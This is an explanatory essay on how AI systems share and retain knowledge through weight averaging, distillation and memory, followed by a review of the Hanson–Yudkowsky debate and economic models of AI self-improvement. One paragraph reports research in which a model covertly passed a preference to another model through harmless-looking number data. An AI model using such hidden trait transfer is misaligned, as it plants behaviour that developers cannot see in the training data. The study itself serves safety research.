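Geoffrey Hinton says in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024) that he had spent 50 years assuming computers would improve if they became more like brains. In early 2023, while trying to run language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts, he decided that digital models were better because they can share knowledge in a way brains cannot. Copies of one model can each study different data and then combine what they have learned. People share knowledge through sentences, and the listener has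 to work out how to change her own synapses so that she might have said the same thing.

Speech, at about 39 bits a second, is a very slow way to send a network. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found similar rates across languages, and CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organization, explains why. Some languages carry about 5 bits per syllable and others about 8, but speakers of the denser languages produce fewer syllables a second. If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, reading them aloud would take

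10¹² × 16 bits ÷ 39 bits/s ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years.

A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second would need 160 seconds.

A model stores less knowledge than its raw size in bits suggests. Engineers can often round each weight to 4 bits with little loss. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights could hold as much information as about 1,600 years of speech.

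A teacher also doesn't need to convey everything she knows, because her student already knows most of it. "The bridge is closed" takes about a second to say and can change a driver's whole route, because the driver already has a map in her head. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that communicating so slowly even helps people, because it forces them to form deep models of the world and of each other. Cloning a large network by talking would take 13,000 years, but teachers normally try to convey much less than that.

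### Why copies can average what they learn

Suppose that *K* copies of a model start with the same weights θ. Each works through its own batch of examples and calculates *g*, the direction in which its error rises fastest. If the batches are the same size, the slope of the average error is the average of the slopes, so the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)/*K*

is exactly what one machine would have calculated from all the batches together. Every copy then has the same new weights, which reflect examples that it never processed. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits in this way.

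Exchanging updates after every step takes a lot of communication. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) reduced it by letting each copy take many steps alone before a central server averaged the weights. They wanted phones to train a shared model without uploading their owners' data, and their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. The result no longer exactly matches training on all the data at once, and it depends on the copies' starting weights.

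McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on 600 images that the other never saw, and then averaged the networks' weights. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights. When they had started from the same random weights, it did better on the full set of images than either network alone.

*Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (2020) explains the failure. The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect what a network does, so two networks can learn the same things in a different order. Suppose the first unit in one network detects loops and the second detects straight strokes, and the other network has them in the opposite order. Averaging the networks produces two units that each respond weakly to both. Each layer in McMahan's networks had 200 units, and the number of ways to order 200 units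 has 375 digits.

A program can sometimes undo the shuffling by matching the units first. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a small test with ten image-recognition networks. Matching clearly improved the averaged network when the originals had started from different weights, but made no difference when they had started from the same weights, because their units already corresponded.

People's brains do not start from a shared set of weights. They differ in their number of neurons, and nobody can say which neuron in one cortex corresponds to a given neuron in another. Even matching the neurons would not be enough to combine what two people have learned. Researchers can match all 302 neurons in one *C. elegans* worm to those in another, but they still cannot combine what the two worms have learned, because they can't read all the synapse strengths in a living worm or set them to new values.

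### The limits of pooling

Large-scale training now uses the same idea. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, divides a training run among several learners, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. The learners train separately for a while. The system then averages their changes,

Δ = average of (old weights − each learner's new weights),

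and a second optimizer uses Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.

The learners don't wait for one another. A central program merges their updates once enough learners have sent theirs, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. The team simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. The cluster did useful work 40% of the time with a single learner and 86% of the time with 16. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained in the usual way, although the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

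All these learners had the same task, predicting text or images from one large collection. Copies that have learned different tasks are harder to combine. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the problem as interference, in which updates learned on one task can conflict with those learned on another. If one copy spent a year on contract law and another on chemistry, the average of the two might be worse at each subject than the copy that studied it.

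Averaging also dilutes rare experiences. If one copy in a thousand sees a case of a rare disease and changes a weight by 1, the average changes by 0.001. Sending the record of the case to the developers would be better, because they could train the model on it repeatedly.

Hinton says pooling is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The arithmetic supports the figure. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, about 4,000 times as many. A single machine could have learned the same things from the same text given enough time, but pooling made it practical to do the training in months. Children learn to speak fluently from far fewer words, perhaps 100 million, so pooling partly makes up for how little a model learns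 from each example.

In the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton says digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. That is reasonable as a comparison of bandwidth, but it applies to copies of the same network that somebody has connected for training. The copies that answer users' questions normally have fixed weights and share nothing with each other.

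### Distillation, or teaching for machines

Two networks with different layouts can't average their weights, but one can learn to imitate the other's outputs. This is called distillation, and Hinton thinks people do something close to it when they teach.

Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the standard method for training one neural network (the student) from another (the teacher) in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher assigns, not just from the right answer. Given a picture of a car, the teacher may assign a very low probability to "truck", but a far higher one than to "carrot". The student can then learn that cars look more like trucks than like carrots, which it couldn't learn from the label "car" alone.

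The smaller probabilities are often too close to zero to have much effect, so the method first raises them. If *z* is the teacher's score for each answer, its probabilities are

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is called the temperature. Scores of 10 for car, 5 for truck and 0 for carrot give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5 they become 67%, 24% and 9%. Training then adjusts the student until its own probabilities are close to these.

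On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When researchers trained the smaller network on the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

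Distillation passes on more with each example than most human teachers can. But as in school, the student has to work through many examples, and it learns only what shows up in the teacher's answers to them.

### When someone else's experience is not enough

Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent may not be able to learn how to act from a record of another agent's behaviour alone. They take this caveat from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021).

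Ortega and colleagues give the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains a prize. So when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize, although the real chance is one half.

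The model's mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it revealed the location, but the model's choice reveals nothing. In the notation that statisticians use for causes,

P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½.

The "do" marks an action the agent chose without the expert's information. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can avoid the mistake if it is trained to treat its own actions this way, but such training requires knowing what caused what in the records.

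The problem disappears when the record includes everything the expert knew. A digital agent can save its complete input, so its copies may be able to learn from its logs without making this mistake. A video of a surgeon, by contrast, leaves out what she felt through her fingers. Medical students who watch her face the same difficulty, but they can ask why she stopped cutting and practise under supervision.

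### Shared errors

Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If eleven people each judge a question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If eleven copies of an equally accurate model always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Randomness in how models write their answers helps a little, but it does not remove errors that the weights make likely.

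Using different models may help less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance, and the models came from many developers.

Unwanted traits can also spread more easily between similar models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly vanished when the two models came from different base models. The shared starting point that makes it possible to average weights apparently also lets traits pass through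 data that looks harmless.

A developer can correct an error in every copy of a program at once, which nobody can do for all the members of a profession. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is more likely in a group of people with different training and experience.

### The burden of knowledge

Everyone is born without any of this knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to study longer or specialize more narrowly before they can add to it. He calls this the burden of knowledge.

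Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) examined American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and famous inventors, Jones estimated that the typical age at which they began productive research rose from about 23 to about 31 over the century. They did not make up for the later start by achieving more later in life. For someone who retires at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens a research career from 42 years to 34, or by about a fifth.

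Longer training has other possible causes, such as competition for university posts. Teams also relieve much of the burden, since no member needs to know everything the team knows. But the findings are consistent with each generation having more to learn and no faster way to learn it.

A company has to train a model only once, and then needs only computers to run a thousand copies. If a physicist needs 25 years of education, a thousand physicists need 25,000 years in total. Storing a model also avoids the loss of knowledge that occurs when people forget or retire, but the model's survival depends on its owner. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

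### What a deployed model remembers

The stored model also learns nothing new. Many writers have compared language models to Henry Molaison, long known as patient H.M., who formed almost no new memories of events after losing most of his hippocampus.

Molaison could still talk, reason and remember much of his earlier life. He could also hold on to new information while he paid attention to it. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to remember the number 584, he kept it in mind for about 15 minutes by working out sums with its digits. Soon after he stopped, he had forgotten both the number and that she had given him one. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights keeps its old knowledge and can use anything in the current conversation, but retains none of that conversation when the next one begins.

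But Molaison could learn skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. A model with fixed weights doesn't gain even this kind of lasting skill from use.

In other ways the model has a large advantage over Molaison. Its *context*, the text it can take into account at once, may hold a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after being given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its context. It did about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The model's developers can also save its conversations and train it on them later, while Molaison's doctors could not give him memories of the days he had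 forgotten.

### Why models forget, and how they might stop

Developers can't simply keep training a model on whatever it encounters in use, because it would tend to lose what it had already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this *catastrophic interference* in 1989, and it is now usually called catastrophic forgetting. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it lost nearly all the first skill while learning the second.

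A network with two weights shows why. Suppose it does task A perfectly when *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 and task B perfectly when *w*₁ = 3. Training on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Training on B then moves them to (3, 1), changing only *w*₁ because *w*₂ has no effect on that task. The sum is now 4, so the network fails at A, even though the weights (3, −1) would have worked for both tasks.

Mixing some old examples into the new training, a method called replay, would find (3, −1). It works well, but the developers have to keep the old data and pay to process it again. Another method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, makes the important weights harder to change. When the network learns task B, it minimizes

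L_B + λ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θᵢ\* is each weight's value after task A, *F*ᵢ estimates how much task A depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old learning. If λ is too high, the network learns little that is new.

Brains may use replay too. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly enough to fit them in with existing knowledge. This would explain why Molaison kept most of his older memories, which were already in his cortex.

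Researchers have recently reduced how much language models forget when they learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues added a large bank of memory slots to a model and updated only the few slots most relevant to each new fact. The model's score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training, and it learned the new facts just as well. An 11% loss is still a lot for a system that would have to learn this way every day, and the model had only about a billion weights.

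At least one company has used continual learning in a product. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, said in September 2025 that it was using records of which suggestions users accepted to retrain its autocomplete model. It released new versions several times a day, and needed two hours or less to release one and collect the data for the next. All its users contributed to one set of weights, much as Hinton describes. But the task was narrow, and users clearly accepted or rejected each suggestion within seconds.

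As of October 2026, no leading developer seems to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as it works. One obstacle is forgetting. SEAL, the MIT system that trains on its own notes, forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Another is that developers test a model before they release it, and the results are less informative about a model that has changed since. Users also may not want what they tell a model to end up in weights that serve everyone else.

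### Notes and long contexts

Most deployed systems get around the problem by keeping notes. The scaffold saves text to a file, searches the file when a new task begins and puts the relevant parts into the model's context. These notes can preserve facts, decisions and instructions for years, and the user can read and correct them. Because the scaffold can supply them automatically, they also work better than a notebook would have for Molaison, who would have had to remember to look in it.

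Notes preserve only what someone can put into words. Reading a description of how to ride a bicycle does not teach a person to ride one. A model that has gradually become good at a company's work within one long session may not be able to write down what makes it good, and models' descriptions of their own methods are unreliable.

Longer contexts delay the problem. At the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI claimed for GPT-5.6, a model would fill a million-token context in about 22 minutes. The standard design compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long text. Newer models do better, but a scaffold that runs for days still has to replace old text with summaries, and each summary loses detail.

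### Writing and institutions

People also keep knowledge in books, databases and scientific journals, which outlast the people who wrote them. These records hold far more than one brain could, and people can copy them as exactly as they can copy a model's weights. Language models got most of their knowledge from these records. On this view, comparing a model with a single mortal brain exaggerates the difference, because the model's knowledge took many people thousands of years to build and write down.

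Writing conveys facts better than skills. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded using written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Institutions can also lose knowledge. In the 2000s, the United States needed to resume production of a secret nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the original product had depended on an impurity, which their cleaner modern methods removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered, so even detailed notes from them would have left it out.

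Hinton's case is strongest on how knowledge is passed on. A saved copy of a network keeps skills that nobody wrote down as well as facts, and a new computer can use both within minutes. People need years of reading and practice, even with libraries.

Software's ability to pass on knowledge by copying is weakest when one model replaces another. If a company continues training an old network, the successor inherits its weights. But if the successor has more layers or a new design, the old weights generally won't fit, and the new model has to learn from text, the old model's outputs and practice, as a student does. The company has to pay for this training once for each design, and large improvements often need a new design.

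## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over self-rewriting minds

Copying spreads an ability without improving it. For an intelligence explosion, a program would also have to use its abilities to improve itself, and each improvement would have to be large enough to speed up the next. The best-known debate about whether this would happen was between Yudkowsky and Hanson, on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a technical report Yudkowsky wrote later.

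"Foom" was their word for a sudden, local jump in an AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition. The jump would take weeks or hours, and the resulting AI would be far ahead of everything else and could quickly develop what would take people decades. Hanson doubted most that the jump would be local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that describes this local scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI architecture and pulls ahead.

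Hanson accepted that growth could suddenly speed up. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. If the next change raised the growth rate by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But Hanson expected much of the economy to take part in the speedup, as happened with industry.

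### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's case for a jump builds on his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. It has five steps.

1. Natural selection designed brains by trial and error. The brains did not make natural selection any cleverer.
2. Brains produced culture, including science, which grew faster and faster.
3. Culture never fed back into the design of brains, so history shows only what a roughly constant brain can achieve.
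4. An AI that was good at designing AI could use what it learned to rewrite its own thinking algorithms. The improved AI could then do the same again.
5. Past growth rates therefore say little about how fast such an AI would improve. A process that works on itself should usually either stall or blow up, because steady growth requires returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

Yudkowsky compared the last step with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out.

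Some readers replied that the loop in step 4 is old. Computers already help engineers design better computers, and our ancestors may have preferred clever partners, so brains helped shape later brains. Yudkowsky thought the second example silly, since nobody chooses a partner because a slight change in his visual cortex will make useful mutations possible later. The example of computers is harder to dismiss because, although the engineer's brain stays the same, if we count the engineer and her computer as one system, part of what does the thinking has been improving for decades.

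Another reader argued that researchers who keep working on one subject need ever more resources to maintain the same pace, and that an AI studying only itself would have the same problem. Yudkowsky answered that bureaucracy and conflicting incentives slow human progress, and that an AI wouldn't have them. These problems may explain some of the slowdown, but not why physicists now need much larger machines to find new particles than they did a century ago.

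Yudkowsky did not think that every program able to change itself would enter runaway self-improvement. A compiler, for example, translates code into a form the machine can run, and often makes it faster. A programmer can have a compiler process its own code. The new compiler runs faster but uses the same methods as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, he expressed the difference in symbols. Suppose that progress has followed some curve *y* = F(*t*), where *t* is time. "Adding a recursion" means replacing this with

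d*y*/d*t* = F(*y*),

so that the pace depends on the level already reached. If *y* = e^*t*, ordinary exponential growth takes *y* from 1 to 2.7 in one unit of time. The new equation, d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, takes *y* from 1 to infinity in less than half a unit. If F is flat or bounded, however, Yudkowsky thought the process could be stuck for a billion years.

One objection made in reply was that it is an open question which AIs, if any, would follow the second equation. This objection is serious because replacing *t* with *y* assumes that extra ability speeds up research in the same way that extra time advanced it, which is what the two men were arguing about.

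### Engelbart and the thousands of small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He wrote that tools often improve one another this way, but the bursts of improvement usually run out. He counted no more than three such bursts in human history that had a lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

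In real life, the engineer Douglas Engelbart came closest to UberTool's plan. In 1962, he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up.

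Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart do much better. Most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use those tools. If intelligence is like other tools, neither a small team nor an AI working alone will find a single idea that puts it far ahead.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He wrote that the key factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse helps a programmer edit her code, but it doesn't make her better at having ideas. Hanson was not sure he understood this distinction, and saw no reason why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than a team of people with good tools would.

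The two men also had different views of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. If he is right, rewriting one central algorithm would improve only a small part of a mind. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he points out another obstacle for a program that keeps rewriting itself. Software tends to "rot" because each change makes it more fragile and harder to change again, so programmers often start over. Hanson expects code written by other code to rot even faster.

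AI progress since 2008 gives both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. A single general method, training a network to predict text, has produced models that can translate, program and do mathematics, which counts against the idea that intelligence needs a separate method for every task. But the models learned from text that millions of people wrote, and several companies have built models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected.

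It is less clear whether the methods improved through small insights or large ones. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly because of many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But in 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain for the largest models to a few changes, above all the switch from older networks to the transformer. Either way, people made these discoveries rather than an AI rewriting itself.

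### What human evolution suggests

In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky turned from historical analogies to the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more ability an AI gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself. He thought the evolution of human brains might give a clue about this return.

Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lines separated roughly six million years ago. Because brains use a lot of energy, selection for more intelligence should have weakened quickly if each increase in size or improvement in design had brought much less benefit than the one before. Instead, brains kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns on improving brains did not diminish sharply between chimpanzees and humans, and that a designer improving an AI might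 not face sharply diminishing returns in that range either.

This is decent evidence against the view that minds in general get stuck just above the level of a chimpanzee. It is weaker evidence about minds above the human level, since no animal has reached that level. Natural selection also selected for the survival of children, not progress in research, and conditions may have favoured intelligence only for a time.

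Hanson interprets the same history differently. He told AI Impacts that language and cultural evolution seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. On this account, people outdid chimpanzees by so much because they began to accumulate what others had learned. That was a one-off gain, and language models already have much of it because they learn from what people have written.

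### Chollet and Hall on what one mind can do

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a related objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and culture as well as its brain. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

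But differences in surroundings can't explain why minds in the same surroundings differ. A chimpanzee brought up in a human home doesn't learn to read a physics textbook. In a reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. However, Go suits this reply unusually well because the program could generate all the experience it needed, which a program learning how cells respond to a drug could not do.

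Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. One example is science, which uses its results to do more science. He thought its progress had been roughly linear even though the number of scientists had grown enormously. Yudkowsky's answer, step 3 of his argument, is that the scientists' brains stayed the same.

The claim that progress is linear also depends on how progress is measured. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen by a roughly constant number of points a year. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points has ten times better odds against the same opponent, so steady growth in points means exponential growth in odds. Science has no measure of progress even as good as Elo, so whether its growth looks linear depends heavily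 on what one chooses to count.

In the debate over the bootstrap fallacy, Hall asked whether every self-improving program must stall as Eurisko did, or whether there is a level of learning ability above which improvement can go on forever. He found two good reasons to doubt that such a level exists. The first is that chimpanzees learn, but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. The second is that every learner needs a bias towards certain kinds of answer, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but reduces what it can learn.

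Hall replied that science seems to escape both limits. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others start from different ones, and the community eventually finds assumptions that fit. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and connect them into something like a scientific community. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined.

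This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must stop. It doesn't show that improvement would speed up, because a community could keep learning forever at a slower and slower pace. Hall expected a slow start partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

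### A model of the loop

Whether improvement speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and how much more research the improved system can do. Economists have a simple model of this, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. In suitable units,

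growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually less than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If a fixed number of people do the research, growth slows. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

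Now let AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The formula becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β),

and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows this factor for two examples.

| | Research effort stays fixed | Research effort grows with *A* |
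|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| λ = 1, β = 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Suppose that the first doubling takes one year. In the upper right case, the next ones take 0.71 years, 0.5 years, 0.35 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take

1 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 3.4 years.

In the lower right case, they take 1.4 years, 2 years, 2.8 years and so on. Ten doublings would take about 75 years.

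AI improves AI in both cases, but this feedback loop overcomes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas only in the first. A program's access to its own code can close the loop by letting *R* grow with *A*, but it doesn't determine λ or β, which depend on how well researchers can divide the work and how many good ideas are left. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about closing the loop, while much of Hanson's is about the exponents, though neither put it this way in 2008.

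### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we should expect the slowing case. His most important evidence is a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity had been falling in many industries. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but in 2014 this took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

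The chip example can also support the opposite conclusion. Over those roughly four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, which makes β about a fifth of λ. If the effort had come from the chips themselves, there would have been far more than enough to keep progress accelerating. The fact that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above zero, but the argument depends on whether β is above λ.

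For the economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 if λ is 1. A loop with those exponents would slow quickly, with each doubling taking more than four times as long as the last. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure performance, as with Chollet's claim about science.

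Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence specific to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the model above, *r* = λ/β, so progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated *r* at around 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and around 1.4 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson concluded that acceleration is quite plausible.

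Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a central value of 1.2. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before at the central value, 2.8 times as long at the low end of the range, and 0.6 times as long at the high end. They thought it about 60% likely that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

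These estimates are rough because researchers have to guess how much effort went into a field, and because much of the apparent progress in software may have come from using more computing power. The data are consistent with values both above and below 1, which have very different consequences.

Ord adds that models of this kind don't describe an intelligence explosion. If *A* measures efficiency, higher *A* means more AI researchers of the same ability, not cleverer ones. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

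### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The model assumes that researchers are all that research needs. But AI researchers also need computers to run experiments, and software can't create more of them. Economists describe such cases with a formula that combines two inputs, here research labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K*:

effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Both inputs start at 1, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, research effort cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) however much labour there is, because *L*^ρ approaches zero as *L* grows.

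| ρ | Most that unlimited AI researchers could raise research effort |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0 or more | no limit |

In the earlier model, this kind of shortage pushes λ towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. Progress would then slow down even if ideas became harder to find only very gradually.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power at four AI companies, using data from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. Their main estimate was about 2.6. When they accounted for the fact that experiments near the size of the largest models now need far more computing power, the estimate fell to about zero, which would make extra researchers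 almost useless without more computers. Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on so little data.

The dispute is therefore largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. Those who expect a bottleneck point out that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Others, including Davidson, reply that AI researchers could choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from each. More efficient software would also let the same computers run more experiments of a given kind. This reply is strong if small experiments are enough, but much weaker if every serious test requires training a model as large as the best ones, because those models have kept growing.

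### Between stalling and blowing up

Yudkowsky thought that only a very narrow range of conditions lay between a process that stalls and one that explodes. In the model, growth is steadily exponential only if λ exactly equals β. But when the two are close, stalling and exploding look similar for a long time. If λ − β is 0.05, the first ten doublings together take 8.6 times as long as the first one. If it is −0.05, they take 11.7 times as long. After ten doublings the software would be about a thousand times better, and an observer might still not know whether its growth would stall or explode.

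Ord finds much more room in between once the model takes account of how long each round takes. Suppose that d*A*/d*t* = *A*² and that *A* starts at 1. The formula reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose instead that each round of improvement takes a full year and adds *A*² at the end. After four years, *A* has gone through

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806.

This is still much faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. However large the gain in each round, the process can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion, the total time is finite, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on add up to more than any limit.

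Ord doubts that rounds of self-improvement could keep getting shorter indefinitely. A program can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but these rewrites soon stop helping if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He thinks it plausible that AI research would first speed up as machines took over from people, then grow exponentially at a much faster rate, and finally level off.

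This also limits what we can learn from measurements. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual model would suggest that it would become infinite within a finite time. But the same numbers fit growth of about e^(0.05*t*²), which stays finite at every time. Whether a process explodes depends on later returns, so we could not predict this even from an accurate estimate that *r* is above 1 today.

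The middle ground could still be dangerous and fast. If automation made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### More chips and more work

AI could also improve hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop would probably come first and has the shortest delays, while chip production requires new factories. Even if the software loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion alone, it might do so together with one or both of the others.

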